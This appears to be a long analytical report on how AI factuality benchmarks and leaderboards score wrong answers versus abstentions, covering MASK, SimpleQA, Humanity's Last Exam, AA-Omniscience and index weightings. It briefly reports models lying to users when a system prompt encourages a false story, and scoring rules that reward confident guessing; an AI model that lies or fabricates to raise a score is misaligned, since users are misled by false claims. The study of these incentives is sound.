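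The negative correlation is less alarming than it looks. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse. A reader pointed out that the honesty score counts every case that isn't a lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief. A small model that knows little has fewer chances to lie, which could make it look honest. The researchers replied that they had also calculated the score without the no-belief cases and that both measures were equally valid.

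MASK also partly measures obedience. Scale Labs' *MASK* page classes 27% of the 500 private examples behind the public ranking as cases where the system prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. Whether a model lies in these cases depends on how it weighs the operator's wishes against the user's interests. That is worth knowing, but it is a very different problem from a model guessing a birthday.

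Rescoring SimpleQA would not reduce these lies, and Kalai and his co-authors do not claim that it would. Their complaint about neglected tests does apply to MASK, however. A developer that never runs the test has no score to improve, and the blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* found that developers had reported MASK results for only a few of the frontier models released since the paper.

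### Answers that go out of date

SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change, because a fixed answer key cannot handle them. People often ask chatbots such questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* explains that its staff annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Civic responsibility covers balance on political questions and not spreading misinformation.

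Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics, but several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

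Gemini's mistake about small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026 is harder to spot. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer of 12,210 wrongly includes the arrivals on 1 August. The sources and the subtraction were fine, and a grader would need the official half-year figure to notice the error.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in general, and hand annotation makes it expensive to add more. In one larger test of this kind, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Neither test could be carried out by rescoring MMLU-Pro.

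It is not yet clear whether companies will act on such findings if no leaderboard includes them. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, wants models to check live, authoritative sources for facts that change and to disclose what they cite. A company could do much of this by making its chatbot search more often. This would make the chatbot somewhat slower and more expensive to run, but wouldn't lower its scores on exam questions. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, hopes that poor results will lead developers to give news the same priority as mathematics and coding, The Straits Times reports. Neither has yet shown that their tests led a developer to change a model.

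### Two numbers or one

A single score with an error penalty doesn't show the mix of right answers, wrong answers and blanks behind it. If each error subtracts one point, a model with 57 right answers, 37 wrong ones and 6 blanks scores 20, and so does a model with 20 right answers and 80 blanks. The first model's results are close to those of GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, which were 43% of the total for GPT-5.5, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

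A buyer learns much more from the two figures than from the 20. Someone who uses a model to suggest leads and checks every one might care more about the 57%, while a helpline would worry about the 37%. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, went further when it tested 11 models with CitizenQuery-UK, a set of over 22,000 questions and answers about British government services. It measured factuality, how often the models abstained and how wordy they were, without combining the three into one score.

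Reformers rightly reply that a rescored benchmark can also publish the shares of right, wrong and blank answers next to its score, so readable results don't require a separate test. Readable figures also may not change anything. GPT-5.5 topped benchmarks even though anyone could look up its hallucination rate. The argument for one blended score is that a ranking needs one, and developers who compete in the ranking will probably care less about whatever it leaves out.

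### Comparing new scores with old ones

Researchers use accuracy on a fixed benchmark to track progress over time. If MMLU-Pro began deducting points for wrong answers in 2027, nobody could tell from the headline scores whether a 2027 model answered more questions correctly than a 2024 model. Adding a separate test leaves the benchmark's scoring unchanged, so its scores remain comparable across years.

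Kalai and his co-authors would keep a run with a penalty of zero, which gives an accuracy figure, but one that isn't directly comparable with the old figure because each question now includes an instruction to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points on SimpleQA from this instruction, and on a chart that mixed the two methods, that gain would look like new knowledge. An operator could avoid this by also running the plain questions, or by scoring the existing answers with a penalty the prompt didn't mention, which leaves the accuracy figure unchanged.

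Old series of scores also lose their value as models approach the maximum score. GPT-5 thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, and Fan and colleagues estimate the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%, which leaves little improvement to track.

Separate tests do not stay comparable for long either. Vectara replaced the data behind its hallucination leaderboard with a larger and harder set, so the new rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones. HalluHard relies on live web searches, whose results change. It also uses a model to play the user, and that model bases its follow-up questions on the previous answers, so two models tested on the same day get different questions after the first turn. A multiple-choice exam with a fixed answer key is far easier to repeat, which is one reason to rescore existing exams.

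### Using both

The two strategies are mostly compatible. Rescoring suits questions with short, fixed answers, where guessing currently raises scores. Citations, long conversations, changing facts and lies need separate tests. A separate test can also influence rankings without changes to the older benchmarks, as AA-Omniscience did when it became part of a composite index.

Separate tests could also state the penalty for an unsupported claim in advance, which would let a model adjust how much it says. The *HalluHard* website ranks models by hallucination rate, which favours a model that says very little. Suppose one reply makes ten claims, seven of them supported, and another makes three, all supported. Their hallucination rates are 30% and 0%, so the short reply wins, however useful the long reply's seven supported claims are. Fan and colleagues check a fixed number of claims per reply partly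 to counter this, but a random five have the same error rate on average as the full reply. If each supported claim earned a point and each unsupported one lost L points, the long reply would score 7 − 3L and the short one 3. The long reply would win by 4 to 3 if L were 1, but lose by −2 to 3 if L were 3.

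## Who decides how a benchmark is scored

Rewarding abstention requires changing a benchmark's scoring rule, and for most well-known benchmarks no single organisation can do that for everyone. At least five groups produce, report or use a score: benchmark authors, software maintainers, leaderboard operators, developers, and the press and buyers. Each can replace or ignore the rule it was given.

### From question to headline

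A benchmark's creators write the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule. If a language model does the grading, they also write its instructions, which determine what counts as an abstention. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, cuts SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions and revises its grading. Its instructions count a reply as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without choosing one, and they accept a range for many numerical answers. For example, the answer key puts the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 wrong, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. With a one-point penalty for errors, that change alone would raise the answer's score from −1 to 1.

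Many people run benchmarks with shared software, whose maintainers decide which figures it reports. The UK AI Security Institute's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a documentation page for such software, lists the shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers, the share right among those attempted, and a combined score. Anyone who runs the test with this software sees the abstention rate by default. If the software reported only accuracy, most users would probably do the same.

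Leaderboard operators choose the tests and their weights. Stanford's HELM team chose tests for its Capabilities leaderboard by three criteria, which Kalai and colleagues quote: whether the best models had already mastered the test, how recent it was, and its quality, including how widely it was used. The Open LLM Leaderboard's operators also looked for widely used tests. These criteria favour established tests over newly rescored versions. An operator can avoid this problem by writing its own test, as Artificial Analysis did with *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

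Developers then decide which results to publish when they launch a model, and journalists and buyers often repeat a single number. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) introduced four factuality tests and an overall score that averages accuracy across them. Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, holds the private questions, tests the models and runs the leaderboard. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reported the top three overall scores as 68.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.8 for GPT-5. A change of just over 1.2 points on one of the four tests would swap second and third place.

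### SimpleQA and its three scores

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA to measure whether models know what they know, and they proposed several ways to score it. They reported the share of all questions a model got right and the share it got right among those it attempted. They combined the two into an F-score using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempted questions right needs to get only 19% of all questions right to match that score.

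The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. If c is the share of questions a model gets right and a the share it attempts, the harmonic mean of c and c/a simplifies to

F = 2c/(1 + a).

Suppose the model attempts one more question, with probability p of being right. Counted in questions, this adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so F rises whenever 2p is greater than F, or

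p > F/2.

A model with an F-score of 30% can raise its score by answering any question it is more than 15% sure of. A penalty of about 0.18 points per wrong answer would set the same threshold. The threshold never exceeds 50%, even for a nearly perfect model, and it is lower for weaker models, although they have more reason to be careful.

Wei and colleagues described a milder version of this loophole, and thanked Adam Kalai for pointing it out in July 2024, more than a year before his own paper on the subject. They also proposed a score that removes the loophole by deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. But they called the size of the penalty "somewhat arbitrary" and left the penalised score out of their results table. In their results, GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 38.2% to 28.9% on accuracy and by 38.4 to 35.0 on the F-score. With a penalty of one point, GPT-4o would fall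 behind, scoring about −23 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −7.

In early press coverage of the test, The Decoder reported how many questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet got right and how many it got wrong, rather than a single score. It also called it desirable that smaller Claude models declined to answer more often when uncertain.

Google's revised version kept the F-score as its final metric. The table shows three pairs of models from Haas and colleagues' published results. The last column is calculated from their figures.

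| Model | Accuracy | F-score | Points per 100, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51.6% | 51.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 28.2 | −41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 23.4 | −50.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 24.6 | −5.8 |

In each pair, the first model leads on accuracy and the second on the other two measures. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by a tenth of a point on F-score, although Gemini gave more than four times as many wrong answers, so whoever chooses the measure decides whether these two models look equal or far apart.

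Two months later, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* presented a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified as progress on "factual accuracy", without naming the metric. In December, Google DeepMind called the same figure accuracy and gave 54.5% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SimpleQA Verified paper gives that model an accuracy of 55.3% and an F-score of 55.6, so the 54.5% may come from a later run. Google either dropped the F-score, its own researchers' metric, or mislabelled it as accuracy. The two metrics are nearly equal for Google's own models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted 98.9% of the questions. But readers who take accuracy to be the test's standard measure will underrate models that abstain more.

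Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, moved further from the benchmark's original scoring rule. It reports the share of questions answered correctly because, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, this is easier to interpret. Epoch AI runs the test itself, partly to supply scores for its composite index, while Google maintains the official leaderboard. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Haiku therefore could not have scored above 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct.

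In August 2026, Epoch began telling models with every question that there is no penalty for being wrong, and asking for their single best guess. It added this instruction on the advice of Generality Labs, which had helped to develop and test it. They chose the wording after trying nine versions, and the question without any instruction, on 12 models. Among the models Epoch retested, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

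This removes the disadvantage for cautious models, as Kalai and his co-authors wanted. It also removes nearly all evidence of which models are cautious, so Epoch now uses the same 1,000 questions to test knowledge, while Google uses them to test both knowledge and caution. OpenAI, which created the original questions, controls neither version.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its second column

Humanity's Last Exam also tests whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reported the calibration error beside accuracy. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question and got 10% right would have an error of 80%.

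| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than 4 points on accuracy, but its calibration error was 22 points lower. Comparing them on accuracy alone would miss the larger difference. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it announced a score of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, which was the model's accuracy.

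Accuracy was also a poor guide near the bottom of the table. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a program that guessed at random on these and left the rest blank could score nearly 5%, well above GPT-4o's score. The creators warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The test's creators had more control than usual over how it was scored, since Scale AI helped create it and also hosts a leaderboard for it. Even so, the calibration error printed alongside accuracy did not count towards the ranking. It would have been a bad replacement for accuracy anyway, since it doesn't measure hallucination. But an operator could use the confidence figures to calculate a penalised score without any new runs, by treating each answer below a chosen confidence as a blank and deducting points for the wrong answers that remain. Most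 models would do badly because they often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and a developer is unlikely to put a negative score in a launch announcement if it can quote a positive one.

### SWE-bench and the limits of a developer's influence

University researchers created SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI, working with them, released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human programmers had checked. The new set left out many unfair problems but kept the pass-or-fail grading. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned it, saying that some of its tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems in training. In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI.

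OpenAI could therefore help to clean up a benchmark, audit it, stop quoting it and recommend another. It could also run the public problems with a stated penalty and publish the results, but it could not change the rule on the public leaderboard or make its rivals report a penalised score. When a developer stops quoting its score on a test, rivals can keep quoting theirs, and people may suspect that the developer was doing badly.

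OpenAI's researchers had named SWE-bench as a benchmark that should adopt confidence targets, but none of the company's reasons for leaving it concerned abstention. A developer can influence a test it does not own mostly by giving it attention or withdrawing that attention.

Developers have even less influence over how private questions are scored. Google could make its own version of SimpleQA because OpenAI had published the questions and answers. Nobody can do the same with the private part of Humanity's Last Exam or the FACTS suite without the organisation that holds it, so that organisation can impose a scoring rule on everyone who wants an official result.

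### Human exams have an owner

The College Board owns the SAT, so it could change the scoring rule for every candidate at once. It used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. It ended the deduction with the redesigned SAT, first given in March 2016, and said the simpler rule would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. It had already dropped the deduction from its Advanced Placement exams in 2011.

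This was the opposite of the change that Kalai and his co-authors want, but there is a reasonable case for it. Deducting points for wrong answers makes the score depend partly on a student's willingness to take risks, which a university may not care about. Two students who know the same amount can get different scores because one leaves more blanks. Epoch's instruction to guess deals with the same problem in models. But a student who guesses in an exam knows that different rules apply outside it, whereas a language model trained on exam-like tasks may keep guessing when it talks to customers.

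Several Indian entrance exams still penalise wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, JEE Main and NEET normally give four marks for a right answer and deduct one for a wrong answer. GATE deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a one-mark multiple-choice question.

| Exam | Penalty as a share of the marks for a right answer | Confidence threshold | Chance of a blind guess being right |
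|---|---|---|---|
| SAT before 2016 | 1/4 | 20% | 20% |
| JEE Main and NEET | 1/4 | 20% | 25% |
| GATE, one-mark questions | 1/3 | 25% | 25% |

On the old SAT and on GATE, a blind guess neither gains nor loses marks on average, and on JEE Main and NEET it still gains a little. The exam boards chose penalties that roughly cancel the benefit of blind guessing and did not try to measure the harm of a wrong answer. Their example therefore supports a small penalty on multiple-choice benchmarks better than it supports the penalties of 3 or 9 that Kalai and colleagues tested.

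Even the College Board had limited freedom to change its scoring. Its main rival, the ACT, had no deduction for wrong answers, and students could choose between the two exams. The redesign also made old and new SAT scores hard to compare, so the board published tables for converting between them. Benchmark operators have an easier job because they can run an old model on the new test, as long as its developer still offers it, instead of estimating its score.

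### Why moving alone is costly

OpenAI's preprint describes rescoring as a "socio-technical" remedy, and the social part is harder than the technical part. Suppose two companies have identical models. Each model scores 60 on an accuracy leaderboard if it abstains when unsure and 70 if it guesses. If both companies' models do the same thing, they tie, but if only one abstains, it loses by 10 points. A company that cares mainly about its rank will therefore guess, whatever it expects the other to do. If both abstained, they would still tie, and their customers would see fewer false statements.

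Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain would not hold for long unless someone could check it, because each company could gain 10 points by guessing. A one-point penalty for each wrong answer would remove the dilemma by cutting the guesser's score from 70 to 40, so each company would abstain out of self-interest.

The operators who would have to change the score have a different problem. If one leaderboard adds a penalty, its new results can't be directly compared with its old ones or with those of other leaderboards. Developers may quote a competing leaderboard that still reports accuracy, and readers may go there for the familiar number. If most leaderboards changed together, each would have less reason to go back, because plain accuracy would then be unusual. Operators therefore mainly need a way to change their scoring at the same time, while developers need something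 that stops them from cheating.

How hard it is for an operator to change its scoring on its own depends on how it collects and records results. Epoch could retire its old scores because it runs the test itself and could run the models again. An operator that relies on results from developers would have to ask all of them for new ones. An operator that has kept separate records of wrong and unattempted answers can add a column of scores that penalise wrong answers, but it must still decide which column to rank the models by.

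A public body could make everyone change their scoring at the same time, but no government or standards body appears to have set a rule for how general AI benchmarks must score abstentions. The British institute's software reports unattempted answers separately, but nobody has to use it or publish all its results. A modest rule would require companies that advertise a benchmark score to include the shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers. Regulators could impose that without first deciding how many points to deduct for an error.

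## How leaderboard operators and benchmark authors have responded

An operator that runs its own tests can change its ranking without waiting for regulators or competitors. Artificial Analysis did so in January 2026, when it added a hallucination test to its Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks into one score out of 100. According to VentureBeat, developers and business customers watch the company's rankings closely. Artificial Analysis kept binary grading on most of the other benchmarks, so its approach lies between adding a separate test and rescoring the established ones.

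### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis announced the test in November 2025, about two months after the OpenAI preprint. Its launch article, *AA-Omniscience*, makes much the same diagnosis as Kalai and his co-authors, saying that "every major evaluation dataset" perpetuates hallucination, but it limits this criticism to knowledge. The company argues that a model should never make up a fact, whereas an attempt at writing new code can be useful even if it might fail.

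The original questions covered 42 topics, from taxation to Python data libraries. An AI agent wrote them from academic and industry sources, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The main result, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and at launch only three models scored above zero.

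In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or left blank. Leaving out the right answers makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model does when it lacks the answer, because a model that gets more questions right has fewer chances to be wrong. But leaving them out also means the rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 30 blank. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it later gets 20 of the blank questions right, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it still gets only 20 wrong.

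People also confuse the net score with the hallucination rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Gemini 4 Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest net score, 54. On Artificial Analysis's own page, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, 4% against 11%.

In October 2026 the company cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. It also published a new sample. Across 86 models, scores on the sample and on the private questions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.991), so developers can estimate a model's score before releasing it.

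### From launch to 15% of the index

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, it said the test would complement its Intelligence Index. Two months later, it made the test part of the index. Version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. VentureBeat reported that they were dropped because the best models had nearly mastered them, and did not mention binary grading.

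The index counts accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) as separate components instead of using the net score. Their weights have changed twice.

| Version | Introduced | Accuracy | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its new weights to a shift towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It gave no reason for making accuracy worth twice as much as non-hallucination. The September increase is easier to explain, because Artificial Analysis (2026) wanted more weight on private questions, which developers cannot train on, and AA-Omniscience was one of its private tests. By version 5.0, private questions or answers accounted for 60% of the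 index, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

Artificial Analysis's current methodology lists nine tests. The last column shows whether a model gains anything by declining to answer or attempt the task.

| Test | Task | Weight | Scoring | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% | Pass-or-fail checks and comparisons with other models' work | None listed |
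| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Share of objectives completed, or zero if the model breaks a safeguard | None, though stopping early protects points already earned |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Reply must meet every criterion | None |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Tests and a rubric, with zero for any serious fault | None |
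| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a command-line terminal | 10% | Work must pass every test | None |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work in a terminal | 15% | Work must pass every test | None |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | Right or wrong, with zero for no answer | None |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 10% + 5% | Accuracy and non-hallucination rate | Only in the 5% for non-hallucination |
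| HLE-Diamond | Revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Right or wrong | None |

So 5% of the index gives credit for abstaining, and the other 95% does not.

AutomationBench-AA discourages a different kind of gamble. Suppose a model has completed six of ten objectives, and a failed attempt at the seventh would break a safeguard, such as a rule against emailing the wrong customer. Success would add a tenth of the task's credit, but failure would lose the six tenths already earned. The attempt raises the expected score only if its chance of success is above 6/7, about 86%. The penalty doesn't discourage risky attempts by a model that has completed no objectives, because it has no credit to lose.

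### When a guess pays

Artificial Analysis publishes enough detail to work out when a guess raises a model's index score. Let a be accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions. AA-Omniscience then contributes

10a + 5(1 − h)

points to the index. Suppose the model answers one more of the N questions instead of leaving it blank, and has a chance p of being right. A right answer raises accuracy by 1/N. It also takes a question out of the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises that rate by about h/[N(1 − a)]. A wrong answer leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the hallucination rate by 1/[N(1 − a)]. Multiplied by N, the expected change in the index is

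p[10 − 5h/(1 − a)] − 5(1 − p)/(1 − a).

This is above zero when

p > 1/(3 − 2a − h),

provided that the right-hand side is positive, as it is for every model below.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 57% | 86% | 100% |
| 68% | 69% | Never |

For a model at 50% on both measures, a guess must be more than two thirds likely to be right to raise the index, compared with 50% for the net score. On this test alone, the index therefore discourages guessing quite strongly, even though non-hallucination has only half the weight of accuracy.

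The last row describes a real model, Claude Fable 5.1, which had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong and its hallucination rate was about 69%. For every hundred questions, it received about 8.36 index points on AA-Omniscience. Answering one more of the blanks correctly would have lowered this to 8.35. Correcting one of its wrong answers would have raised it to 8.51, but leaving that question blank would have raised it to 8.52. These differences are too small for anyone to train a model to withhold correct answers, but a score should not fall when a model gives an extra right answer.

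The same fault was more common under version 4.0. With equal weights, the threshold is 1/(2 − a − h), so giving a right answer instead of a blank lowered the index whenever accuracy and the hallucination rate added up to more than 100%. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a total of 142%. Doubling the relative weight of accuracy made the problem rarer, whether or not Artificial Analysis intended this. Using the net score would eliminate it, since the threshold would be 50% for every model.

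Splitting the score also lets a useless program earn points. One that answered "I don't know" to everything would have 0% accuracy and a 0% hallucination rate, giving it 5 index points, the same as a model that knew half the answers and invented the rest. However, the useless program would get almost nothing on the other eight tests, so it could not rank well.

The thresholds in the table hold only if abstaining on AA-Omniscience leaves the other scores unchanged. If a model at 50% on both measures were just as cautious on HLE-Diamond, and had as many doubtful questions there, its threshold would fall from 67% to 40%. If every test in the index had as many doubtful questions, the threshold would fall to 10%. The true threshold is probably between 10% and 67%. On the coding tests, a model can often run its work before submitting it, and it has less reason to submit nothing.

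### What lower hallucination is worth in the ranking

Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 86% to 36% adds 2.5 points (5 × 0.5) to its score on the 100-point index if its accuracy stays the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, respectively, had these rates on the original version of the test. Shortly after version 5.0 came out, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, so a gain of 2.5 points would have moved GPT-6 Astra from third to first.

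A model that becomes more cautious usually loses some right answers too. Suppose GPT-5.5, which gets 57% of its answers right and about 37% wrong, gave up one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided, as GPT-5 did with the consistency check on SimpleQA. Reaching a hallucination rate of 36% would then lower its accuracy by about 4 points, which would reduce its gain from 2.5 index points to 2.1. At Gemini 3 Pro's rate of one right answer for every two wrong ones, its accuracy would fall by 9 points and it would gain 1.6 index points. An equal loss of accuracy on HLE-Diamond would reduce that gain by another 0.9 index points.

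The component can therefore decide which of two closely scored models ranks higher, but a model can still rank first with a high hallucination rate. In April 2026, under the old weights, the 50-point difference in hallucination rate lowered GPT-5.5's index score by about 3.1 points relative to Claude Opus 4.7's. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 still led by three points. In July, Claude Opus 5 took first place by one point although its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. At the 4% weight then used, that rise lowered its score by just under 0.6 of a point.

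The total score is also reported more widely than its components. For example, AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs gives a model's total and four category scores, where data are available (Raschka, 2026). Non-hallucination makes up a fifth of the "General" category, so readers of the gallery cannot see it separately. This does little to weaken developers' incentive to reduce hallucination, since doing so still helps raise the total. But a buyer who wants to know how often a model makes things up has to look elsewhere.

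### Why the other tests stayed binary

Artificial Analysis includes a hallucination test in its headline ranking without anyone having rescored the older benchmarks, which weakens the claim that such tests necessarily remain marginal. The rest of the index, however, supports Kalai and his co-authors' complaint that binary grading is the norm. All nine tests entered the index in their present form in September or October 2026, a year after the preprint, and only AA-Omniscience gives explicit credit for abstaining.

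The company's distinction between facts and coding attempts justifies some of this. If generated code fails its tests, the programmer finds out and can try again, while a false date in a report may go unnoticed. The argument doesn't apply to HLE-Diamond, half of which is knowledge questions. Those 500 questions make up 5% of the index, the same weight as non-hallucination, and they reward the guessing that the company says models should never do on matters of fact.

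Artificial Analysis could probably change this itself, since it already uses its own scoring rules for tests that other people wrote. For AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, it sorted the checks into objectives and safeguards and gave no credit for any task in which a model broke a safeguard. It could also penalise errors on HLE-Diamond without rerunning the models, because the official prompt still includes a request for a confidence figure with each answer.

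It has gone further in a legal test that is not part of the index. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, built with the legal software company Harvey, contains 120 private tasks. Three judges check each document a model produces against a list of criteria, and against the source documents for hallucinations. A single material hallucination reduces the credit for the task to zero, even if the document meets every criterion. This gives a model good reason to leave out a doubtful claim that the task does not need. But if a criterion requires the claim, the model might as well guess, because a document without it would also score zero.

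The history of the index also suggests that established benchmarks may not stay in use long enough for rescoring to matter. In late 2025, the index still included three of the ten benchmarks in the survey by Kalai and colleagues. It dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026, GPQA in September and the original Humanity's Last Exam in October. If the maintainers of MMLU-Pro had spent a few months agreeing on a penalty, their work would have had no effect on this ranking. It might be more useful to persuade people designing new benchmarks to include credit for abstaining.

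Frequent replacement also makes the index a poor record of progress, so an error penalty would not disrupt a long series of comparable scores. IT之家 reports that Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for long-term comparison alongside version 5.0. The Progress Index places major models released since November 2022 on a single scale. An operator that changes a scoring rule can likewise keep the history in one index while improving the incentives in another.

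### Indices for particular professions

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for six professional fields. It gives non-hallucination 10% of the weight in the legal and healthcare indices, twice its weight in the main index. But it gives knowledge at least three times as much weight as non-hallucination, and the ratio between the two determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. A larger share for non-hallucination can therefore still leave a weaker incentive not to guess.

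The last column extends the earlier calculation to a model that scores 50% on both measures, assuming the knowledge component is plain accuracy on the same questions.

| Index | Knowledge | Non-hallucination | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0 | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Healthcare and medical | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Legal | 35% | 10% | 44% |
| Finance and accounting | 30% | 5% | 29% |
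| Strategy and operations | 30% | None | 0% |
| Engineering | 35% | None | 0% |
| Economics | 35% | None | 0% |

On these assumptions, the legal index encourages a model to answer when it is only 45% sure of a statute, but the main index would discourage this. The engineering index never discourages guessing on its knowledge questions, which is hard to defend in a field where someone may rely on a figure for a beam's strength.

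The company bases the weights on how often each ability comes up in a profession's work, using a classification modelled on O*NET, the American database of occupations. This is a sensible way to measure how useful a model would be, but it doesn't measure how much damage an error does. Lawyers may need to recall a statute far more often than they need to admit that they can't, yet a single invented case can do more harm than many successful searches can make up for.

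The healthcare index has another safeguard in MLCR-AA, a test about long medical records that makes up 15% of the index. A reply fails if at least two of three judges find that it contradicts the record, even on a point outside the reference answer. As in the legal test, this rule encourages models to leave out unnecessary claims but gives them no credit for declining to answer.

### What other maintainers have done

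HLE-Diamond, the creators' own revision of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, still has no separate grade for an abstention. Under the grading instructions that Artificial Analysis reproduces, the grader records "None" if a reply contains no final answer, and a confidence of 100% if it states no confidence. "None" cannot match the reference answer, so a model that simply replied "I don't know" would be recorded as wrong and completely certain, which would worsen its calibration error. Adding a separate category for abstentions would fix this without changing how the benchmark measures accuracy.

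Google DeepMind ranks models by plain accuracy in the part of its FACTS suite that tests knowledge from memory, but it also publishes how often they decline to answer and how often they are right when they do answer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the time and was right in 64.3% of its attempts, while OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% of the time and was right in 58.2%. On plain accuracy, o3 is slightly ahead, by about 57% to 56%. Google DeepMind could use the same data for a ranking that penalizes errors, and with a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5 would lead by about 25 points to 16.

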